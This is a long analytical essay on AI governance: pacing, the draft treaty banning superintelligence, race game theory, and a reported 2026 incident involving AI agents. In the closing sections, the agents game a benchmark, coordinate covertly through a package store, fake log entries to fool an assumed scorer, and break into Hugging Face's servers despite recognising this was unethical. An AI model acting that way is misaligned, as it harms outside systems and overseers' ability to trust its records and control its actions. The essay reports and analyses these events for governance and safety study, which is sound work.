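Altman says companies needn't wait for an exemption before they start. This is plausible for evaluators, safety cases and published measurements, which each company can adopt on its own. Starting without an exemption is riskier for OpenAI's shared capability limits, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back their products. A waiting period required by law would avoid this problem, since each company would be obeying the law. Amodei's turn to legislation therefore answers this objection better than his September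 plan did, if Congress passes such a law in time.

### The objection about China

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that a slowdown would help China catch up. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, if every American company matched Anthropic's six weeks, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

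A law would delay American companies year after year. Suppose they build two generations of models a year and each new model doubles the speed of research. By the earlier formula, a wait of 60 to 90 days would then lose them two to three months of progress a year. If Chinese laboratories moved as fast as American ones would have without the law, the American lead would last between two and six years. That is longer than the year or two Amodei wants, but it would be shorter if China were closer than he thinks or AI sped up research more.

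Amodei hopes the three chip bills now before Congress will lengthen the lead over China. thezvi thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei says, especially if the question is whether China could advance the frontier rather than just follow it. The theft of a model could wipe out the lead, so a delay that Anthropic spends on protecting its models could preserve more of the lead than it uses up.

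## Stop: prohibit superintelligence by treaty

Pacing can only work if careful researchers, given enough time, can make superintelligence safe. Yudkowsky and Soares think they can't, at least with anything like present methods. They want every country to stop trying to build superintelligence, under a treaty that the United States and China would lead and enforce.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

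Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim than their title suggests. They argue that nobody can build a safe superintelligence with current techniques and the present understanding of AI, not that nobody ever could. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* finds three premises that they defend at length and two that they mostly assume. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to.
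2. Nobody can soon build one that lacks the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. (The book mostly assumes this.)
3. Present methods will almost certainly give it goals whose pursuit kills everyone as a side effect, whoever builds it and however carefully.
4. None of the existing plans for preventing this would work.
5. Waiting for clearer warnings makes no sense. (The book mostly assumes this too.)

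They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until the methods and the understanding have changed, and that governments should act now.

The reviewer finds the premise about power easy to accept, and compares people who hope to trap a superintelligence with five-year-olds planning to steal cookies. The premise about goals rests on how models are trained. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals themselves, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call such systems "grown, not crafted". A superintelligence might kill people without hating them, because it used up something they need to live or wanted to stop them from building a competitor.

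This shows that training is unreliable, but not that it must fail. The reviewer points out that training does make models dependable at some things, such as simple sums. After reading the book, the reviewer was no more certain that nobody could shape a superintelligence's goals. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, and calls the book "a daisy chain of thought experiments". The forum post *Book Review* takes a position between these critics and the book. It says that everyone would probably die if superintelligence were built, and that this is enough to make building it unwise.

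### Where stopping parts from slowing

Supporters of slower strategies mainly reject the claim that care makes no difference. Amodei accepts that a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic, but he expects developers to find and fix the faults of each model before they build the next. *AI 2027* also calls for more time rather than a ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

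MIRI's governance researchers answer this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains their draft treaty. They argue that the hardest alignment problems will probably appear only once AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. If so, developers could study a long series of weaker models and still be guessing about how to align the first one that capable. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle the dispute, because people could still recover from it.

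Someone can support a ban without being sure that the book is right. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Suppose that a government would gain V from a superintelligence that obeyed it, would lose D if humanity died, and puts the chance of extinction at q. Building is worth the gamble only if

(1 − q)V > qD

With q at 10%, building is worthwhile only if D is less than nine times V. Few people would put the loss of everyone alive that low, so a 10% risk is a good argument against building. But the formula compares building with a world in which nobody builds. A government that expects its rival to go ahead faces much of the risk anyway, and may decide to race. The treaty is supposed to change that expectation.

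### What the draft treaty would forbid

Scher and colleagues think the United States would gain only about six months by pausing alone, because a Chinese company would then catch up. A pact between the two countries might last a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Their draft treaty therefore starts with the United States and China and is meant to bring in everyone else. The two would form an Executive Council, in which each has a veto, and a technical body would track chips and adjust the limits. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls the text "a starting point", and the drafters describe their numbers as guesses.

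The treaty would limit training by the total number of operations used. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anything larger would be banned. The treaty would also ban further training of existing models above 10²³ operations, because many of those models are already public and nobody can recall them.

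The upper limit is strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), GPT-4 was the first model to exceed 10²⁵, so a new model could use less than a tenth of the computing power used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The new model could still be better in some ways, since training methods have improved.

### Gathering the chips

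Governments would enforce these limits by controlling chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The book's limit was about half that. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find, and they would let the technical body lower the limit.

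The number also fits the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ low-precision operations a second, so the time they need for C operations is

t = C / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) seconds

Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could reach 10²² operations, where the reporting rule begins, in about a week. Reaching 10²⁴, the size that the treaty bans outright, would take two years.

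Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, and large data centres could stay where they are. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and factories that they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would monitor the data centres with cameras and measure their power use and network traffic. They might also slow the connections between chips, which would make training much harder but still let a finished model run. If inspectors couldn't tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

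The draft would let the public keep using existing chatbots, and this is now its most outdated part. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once there were models that could do this, a treaty would have to control how people ran AI as well as how they trained it, which would be more invasive. METR has since concluded that AI assistance is probably the main reason Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast. When Scher and colleagues published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still thought it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". A treaty signed now would probably need tighter rules on running the best existing models.

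### Limits on research

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no permission could match what a run at the upper limit can achieve today. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research too, though they concede that this is normally a bad idea.

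The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered clusters, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Researchers could still work on specialised AI for medicine, materials or factory robots, as long as their work didn't advance general abilities.

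To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so watching most of them may be practical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them could come up with a new idea.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is an American precedent. It makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, writes it down. American courts have never settled whether this violates free speech. A similar rule for machine learning would affect far more people, because many scientists and companies use machine learning for ordinary work.

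### Inspections and force

A member that suspected cheating could ask for a surprise inspection, and the accused country would have to give access within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But the Council must agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look very suspicious, and both countries would keep using their spies and satellites. It is unclear whether that would be enough, or how well anyone could check such a treaty.

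Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, freeze assets and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. They couldn't use the attack to take territory, and other members would promise not to retaliate. Abecassis presents the arrangement as a defensive coalition of former rivals.

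These are mostly the tools of MAIM, but with a red line that both great powers have accepted in advance, which removes some of MAIM's ambiguity. The line is very low. Under the draft, anyone who trains a model above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. In principle, a training run smaller than DeepSeek's could lead to an airstrike, although the draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate. A country outside the treaty hasn't promised not to retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons.

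A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

### Other versions of the ban

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, and then to build international institutions that keep the ban from collapsing. Its third and final phase is to build advanced AI safely. *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, a podcast with ControlAI's founder, describes this phase as developing a science of intelligence and AI that is safe by design.

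In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes stopping companies from building AGI as well as superintelligence. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and he wants companies to make powerful tools instead.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is only one sentence long and names no limit on compute, no enforcer and no date.

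| Proposal | What it forbids | What it leaves legal | What would lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence, large training runs and research that leads towards it | Existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | American and Chinese consent, ideally after a years-long record of solving alignment problems |
| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence, and AI that improves other AI | AI that people can keep under control | At least 20 years, and a science of safe AI |
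| *Keep the Future Human* | AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once | Tools that lack at least one of these qualities | No fixed date; people would first have to know how to control such AI |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Everything else | Broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

Under the Statement, a company could build AGI and use it for research, as long as it stopped short of superintelligence. Aguirre would forbid AGI too. The draft treaty would stop the company from training even its next ordinary model, because nobody can predict which training run will produce something dangerous.

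### Signatures and a bill in Congress

Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the Statement's launch on 22 October 2025, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* soon reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. One count on the Statement's website was 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the total may have grown since. The Future of Life Institute also lists Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The group's breadth is impressive, but the Statement's brevity probably helped attract signatures, as it did for the 2023 statement on extinction risk.

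MIRI says that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for legislative proposals. The most prominent bill so far is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar proposed in September 2026. Besides banning superintelligence, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

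The sponsors define superintelligence so broadly that the term covers AGI. Their summary includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and a prosecutor might argue that some existing models already do. Since the new agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligence, the wording could determine whether companies had to delete products they sell today. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a narrower definition, covering systems superior to people in most domains.

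The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the Statement and the treaty's drafters would allow superintelligence once it was safe. The bill applies only to the United States, though it would make seeking a worldwide ban the aim of American foreign policy. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that staff at leading AI companies had endorsed the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

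### Surveillance, and a ban that might never end

A treaty that lets governments track chips, interview scientists and forbid some kinds of teaching would give them powers that an authoritarian leader could abuse, as Scher and colleagues admit. They reply that governments already inspect dangerous industries closely, citing the resident federal inspectors at American nuclear power stations. They also think the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence in private hands could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

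The warning about an aligned superintelligence is compatible with the argument that nobody knows how to align one, because the two are meant for different readers. Someone who thinks alignment will fail has reason to fear extinction, while someone who thinks it will succeed has to worry about who will control the superintelligence. The reply is weaker against people who expect neither outcome, such as Narayanan and Kapoor. They would see a treaty as guaranteeing surveillance to protect against an unlikely danger.

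The ban could also outlast its purpose. The draft treaty has no end date, and only the accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting the ban. Members would review the treaty every three years, but only the Council could amend it. The United States or China could therefore keep the ban for as long as it liked, and whichever was behind in AI would have a motive to do so. The Statement's "broad scientific consensus" is also open-ended, since nobody has said how many dissenters could block it. The twenty years in *A Narrow Path* are clearer, but they could pass without anyone solving the safety problem. It would be better to decide beforehand who judges the evidence and what tests they will use.

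Such tests might be hard to pass under the ban. Researchers would have to build their record mostly on old or small models, and Amodei thinks they can learn little about strong models from weak ones. The technical body could permit larger training runs for safety research, but each of those runs would also make AI more capable.

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI and America's lead, and hurt industry and financial markets. How much the world would lose depends on what better general models could do that existing models and specialised systems can't.

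### If someone cheats

Critics also fear that a country could win by secretly breaking the treaty while others obeyed it. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) answers that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This is a good answer for leaders who believe the danger is real, because a cheater would die along with everyone else. But a leader who thought his own engineers could control superintelligence would see the treaty as a chance to get ahead while his rivals held back. A treaty would therefore require a shared view of the danger, which Washington and Beijing don't yet have.

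Because the draft leaves the chips intact, a country that broke the treaty openly could turn its data centres back to training fairly quickly. If members had destroyed the chips and closed the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving others much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to compensate for the added risk.

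They also admit that a secret project might survive all this. Leaders who suspected one might then consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence first. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, building it first would save nobody, but leaders who had signed only because they saw a 10% risk might well try.

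## Does the first to build superintelligence gain lasting dominance?

Governments have the strongest reason to race for superintelligence, or to cheat on a treaty against it, if they believe that the winner will stay dominant. To do so, the winner would need a decisive strategic advantage that its rivals could never overcome. The leader would have to turn its better AI into power over its rivals before they catch up. A four-month lead could be plenty for a cyberattack but far too short to build a new arsenal.

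### How a lead could become dominance

Delaney thinks recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one, because chip production and algorithms can still improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader would then use its AI to gain an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. The lead might not grow this way if research depends on slow experiments or on judgment that AI lacks. Espionage could also keep a rival close behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts expect it to make any advantage short-lived.

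New weapons would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, because no country can impose its will on China or the United States while it fears losing its own cities. Rendall and his coauthors describe two ways AI might overcome deterrence. It might find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing could get through.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts both in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage couldn't safely invade a rival with comparable nuclear forces.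 His argument is strongest when the lead is short, since factories still need time to build whatever an AI designs. A lead of years weakens it, because nobody can list the weapons a superintelligence might invent. The argument also applies much less to countries without nuclear weapons.

The leader could instead disable its rivals' AI projects, which is probably the fastest route because the leader could rely mainly on hacking. If nobody else ever finished a superintelligence, even a brief lead would become permanent. But the rivals could rebuild or retaliate, just as they could against a saboteur under MAIM.

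Economic growth is the slowest route to dominance. A country whose economy grew several times as fast as its rival's could eventually outspend it on everything, but new ideas still have to be bought, produced and put into everyday use, which takes time. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security*, RAND's Matan Chorev expects the great powers to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into geopolitical dominance, because they will still need other countries' resources and markets. He also expects emerging powers to fall further behind, since none of them has the chips, money, talent and energy that frontier AI requires. If he is right, the United States and China are more likely to dominate smaller countries than each other.

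### How quickly followers catch up now

The leading AI developers currently have only a short lead. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, and the British government's AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. No company keeps the best model for long, and Amodei estimates that China is rarely more than a year behind.

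Catching up is easier than leading, partly because followers can copy. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman list the main ways to catch up. A rival can steal a breakthrough, use a model whose weights have leaked, find clever ways to train on older hardware, or distil a stronger model. Sullivan and Feldman add that the model may be easy to copy, but the chips, data, expertise and institutions behind it may not be.

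The short lags are good evidence that no company has a decisive advantage today, but weaker evidence about the future, partly because they are measured between released models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders knew, and its rivals could not train their own models on its outputs.

### Why a short lag could matter more later

A four-month lag means little when models improve slowly, but it could matter a great deal if progress speeds up. Suppose the leader automates its research and then makes ten months of ordinary progress every month. By the time a rival four months behind automates its own research, the leader will have made 40 months of progress. The rival is still four months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability has grown tenfold, from four months of ordinary progress to 40.

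An economic model by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a more detailed example. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure that Gan borrows from an AI Futures Project scenario. Progress speeds up because better models help with research and because the supply of compute grows. With Gan's settings, a laboratory's position F, which runs from 0 to 1, after t months satisfies

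1 − 10^(−F) = 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)

The laboratory is only about halfway after 15 months and finishes three months later. A rival four months behind would be about 41% of the way when the laboratory finished, and one seven months behind would be about 25%. These scenarios are invented, but they show why nobody can predict the outcome from today's lags.

The rival's lag would shrink to almost nothing if the rival stole the finished model and had enough chips to run it, and would grow if the leader had much more compute for its automated researchers.

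If nothing else changed, the leader in this example would have four months alone with an AI better than any human scientist. Sullivan and Feldman point out that Washington would then have to decide whether to stop others from reaching the same capability. Its dominance might end when the rival finished unless it intervened, and four months might be enough time for sabotage. How long dominance lasted would therefore depend on both the length of the lead and what the leader was willing to do with it.

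### What a close race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams that believe the first AI will be enormously powerful. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

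The teams also differ from a simple business rivalry in how much they mind losing, which the model calls enmity, or e. At zero, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at one, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ/(en)

or zero if μ is larger than en. With μ at 1, two bitter enemies face a 50% risk and five face 80%. If enmity falls by half, the risk for two teams disappears and the risk for five falls to 60%.

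In this example, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if two bitter enemies can see each other's capabilities. The leading team then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, so it takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a comfortable leader is safer than a close race. It also complicates the case for having rivals watch one another more closely. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Their result also applies to teams that have not agreed on limits, and inspectors who enforce an agreed limit would change the race.

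The model assumes that winning is worth a great deal and that no team can decide against building AI. So it shows how a belief in decisive advantage endangers safety, but not whether a government should race.

### When racing pays

In a simpler game that covers that decision, two governments each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 60. If one races alone, it gets 100 and its rival gets 20. If both race, each gets 50. Any disaster leaves both with 0. These numbers, and the risks below, are illustrative.

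Suppose one racer creates a 10% risk of disaster and two create a 20% risk. A lone racer's expected payoff is then 90% of 100, or 90. If the risks are 50% and 70% instead, the lone racer's expected payoff is only 50.

| A government's expected payoff | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of 10% and 20%: hold back | 60 | 18 |
| Risks of 10% and 20%: race | 90 | 40 |
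| Risks of 50% and 70%: hold back | 60 | 10 |
| Risks of 50% and 70%: race | 50 | 15 |

At the lower risks, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 40, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. At the higher risks, a government does best to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a trust dilemma.

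Trust matters only in the second case. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back when

60p + 10(1 − p) > 50p + 15(1 − p)

which means when p is more than one in three. At the lower risks no amount of trust would be enough.

With these payoffs, the lone racer's risk must exceed 40% before holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back. Most leaders probably believe the risk is lower than that. But the game scores a disaster only 20 points below living under a victorious rival. If extinction counts as −400 instead of 0, holding back is always the better choice, even at risks of 10% and 20%. Leaders who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about racing if they differ on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

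Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a general condition from a similar game, in which speeding up always raises the shared risk. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A cautious country still beats a hasty one with probability x, and haste by either country costs both of them c. Racing always pays when

(½ − x)(A − B) > c

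The winner's expected advantage is A − B. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24, so racing is worthwhile unless the shared cost exceeds 24. If the follower can copy nearly everything, so that B is 80, the left side is only 6. Belief in lasting dominance can therefore make racing rational even when the danger is large, but easy copying can remove much of the reason to race.

Abraham and colleagues also model countries choosing repeatedly whether to cooperate until AGI arrives. Cooperation can last if each country expects many more rounds, because a country that cheats now would lose the benefits of later cooperation. Cooperation is harder to sustain when AGI seems close, since a cheater might win before anyone could punish it. Their model leaves out the possibility that coming second is better, for instance because the second country can avoid the first one's mistakes.

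Adding repeated play to Root's one-round game of mutual sabotage makes the rivalry more unstable, as does adding pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs. Of the factors he adds, only the build-up of shared dangers makes it more stable. The RAND models therefore give conflicting results on whether repetition helps, which is a good reason not to base policy on any one of them.

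*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes that shared danger would restrain the racers. It argues that the catastrophe cancels out when each side compares its options, leaving the fear that the other side will get there first. This is right if a country's decision to race doesn't change the likelihood of disaster, for example because its rival will build superintelligence anyway and one racer is as dangerous as two. But if a second racer adds to the risk, as in the worked game, a country makes itself safer by holding back.

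### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions needed to justify a US race against China to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. They accept these assumptions for the sake of argument: that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

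A sudden and decisive military advantage would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. China might therefore attack the American project before it succeeded, much as the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) predicts. This danger would not arise if China didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but that would be very hard. China might also hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety.

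If China can steal American research, the American lead disappears. Security tight enough to prevent theft would give China more reason to attack, and it would make the work easier to destroy by concentrating it in a few places.

A project that survived all this could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely that is, but they argue that the premises make a loss of control more likely and more harmful. The AI would have to improve extremely fast to leave every other country behind, so researchers would have little time to develop new controls. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it.

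Even an obedient superintelligence would endanger American democracy. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. A coup would become much easier, and if the project were built quickly and in secret, the public would have little chance to prevent one.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, like the worked game at high risk. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. The payoff table seems to contain a mistake, because it gives 2 to a country that holds back alone and 0 to the lone racer, which would make restraint the best choice in every case. These two numbers must be swapped to match their text. Then a country should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its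 rival will too. This low threshold explains why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* works better against starting a race than against continuing one. In a trust dilemma, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, American leaders will build superintelligence if they see a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. The paper gives those leaders a strong reason to reduce the 20% chance, but not to ignore it.

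*Counter considerations on AI arms races* sets out another argument for racing, that the United States' best chance of making its values dominate is to seek decisive advantage even if rivals react badly, perhaps with a pre-emptive strike. Refuting this requires showing that racing is worse than the alternatives, not just that it is dangerous. Katzke and Futerman can't quite do that because they don't estimate the risk of losing control. Their conclusion also depends on governments wanting security above all. A president who wanted dominance for its own sake would place more value on being the sole winner, which could turn the trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

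War is a danger even if superintelligence wouldn't give its builder a decisive advantage. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. Even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive, leaders in Beijing who doubted this might attack an American project to save their deterrent.

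### How copying and China's aims change the answer

Superintelligence is possible in four of the eight worlds that Sullivan and Feldman consider. Their advice for these four is roughly as follows.

| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Catching up is hard | The winner's advantage could last, so the United States might need a new Manhattan Project | The United States leads alone and can afford to pace itself |
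| Catching up is easy | Breakthroughs spread quickly, so defences matter more than containment | The lead is brief, so holding back makes more sense, though China might race in secret |

If AI levels off before superintelligence, they expect a long contest in innovation and adoption with lower stakes.

In Gan's model, easy copying slows the race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and three laboratories would take 69 months to get through a period that would last 18 months if they raced. A rule binding all of them would have the same effect, but one laboratory slowing down alone would achieve much less. Gan warns that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that open findings also reach foreign rivals. His assumptions also partly determine the result, because he sets the strength of the competition so that racing laboratories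 devote half their compute to research.

Sullivan and Feldman are less confident that easy copying would calm governments. Even a short period behind China could leave the United States vulnerable, and if progress kept compounding, whoever arrived first would also start on the next advance first. They recommend racing "defensively" when China is racing and catching up is easy, by staying at the frontier and adding layers of protection with each advance. This advice is reasonable for one country, but if both countries follow it, they will still be racing.

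China's aims are harder to establish than its capabilities. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. Sullivan and Feldman say China may prefer to spread existing AI widely and copy American breakthroughs later, and that different Chinese institutions may want different things. They also expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence. A visible American crash programme might well prompt China to start sooner.

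## What would extra time buy, and what would it cost?

Pacing, a moratorium and a comfortable lead over rivals would all give people more time before superintelligence. That time is worth having only if advanced AI is dangerous and researchers can use the time to make it safer. But in the meantime, people would go on dying of diseases that superintelligence might cure.

### The attack on Hugging Face

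The attack that helped change Amodei's mind began as a test. On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted experiments with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards and meant to keep them isolated from one another. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, which they hadn't intended.

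In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reconstruct what happened next. They found that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in the internal store from which they fetched software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

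Within hours the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they assumed a scorer would check their records and reject any flag they hadn't obtained through the specified flaw. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ruined their own chances on a task to get information for the rest.

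On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found that a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's servers reveal unrelated files, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on those servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

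### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI tool sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak hour. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as interested in helping other agents. These categories overlap, and the investigators had no time to check the sorting closely. According to both accounts, the agents wanted a better score, and neither reports that they wanted to do harm.

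This is only mildly reassuring, because the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined in anyway. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

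One clear sign came on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in the package store. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the agents' earlier messages. It approved new experiments on 7 July, and within about a day agents were leaving messages for one another again. With a few more weeks, OpenAI might have found out why its agents kept doing this.

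The attack shows that a model can describe a limit correctly and still break it, together with hundreds of copies of itself. But the evidence has large gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, couldn't query the main model involved, and relied on AI agents to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. So the attack doesn't show that AI systems seek power for its own sake, or that alignment will fail in more capable models.

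METR wants a fuller inquiry after incidents like this. Investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs and check whether the developer's remedies would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks this could take weeks or months. An inquiry that long might fit into the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants companies to wait, but is unlikely to fit into the 14 days Anthropic is trying.

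### Catching bad behaviour by reading the reasoning

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues also think the usual filters would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they didn't test this. But guardrails only catch misbehavior and don't make a model less likely to attempt it. OpenAI also promises changes to training and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

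The written reasoning was very useful to the investigators because the agents wrote openly about cheating. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of which were apparently small tests. Yet the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning. This is good news for monitoring as long as models keep thinking in writing.

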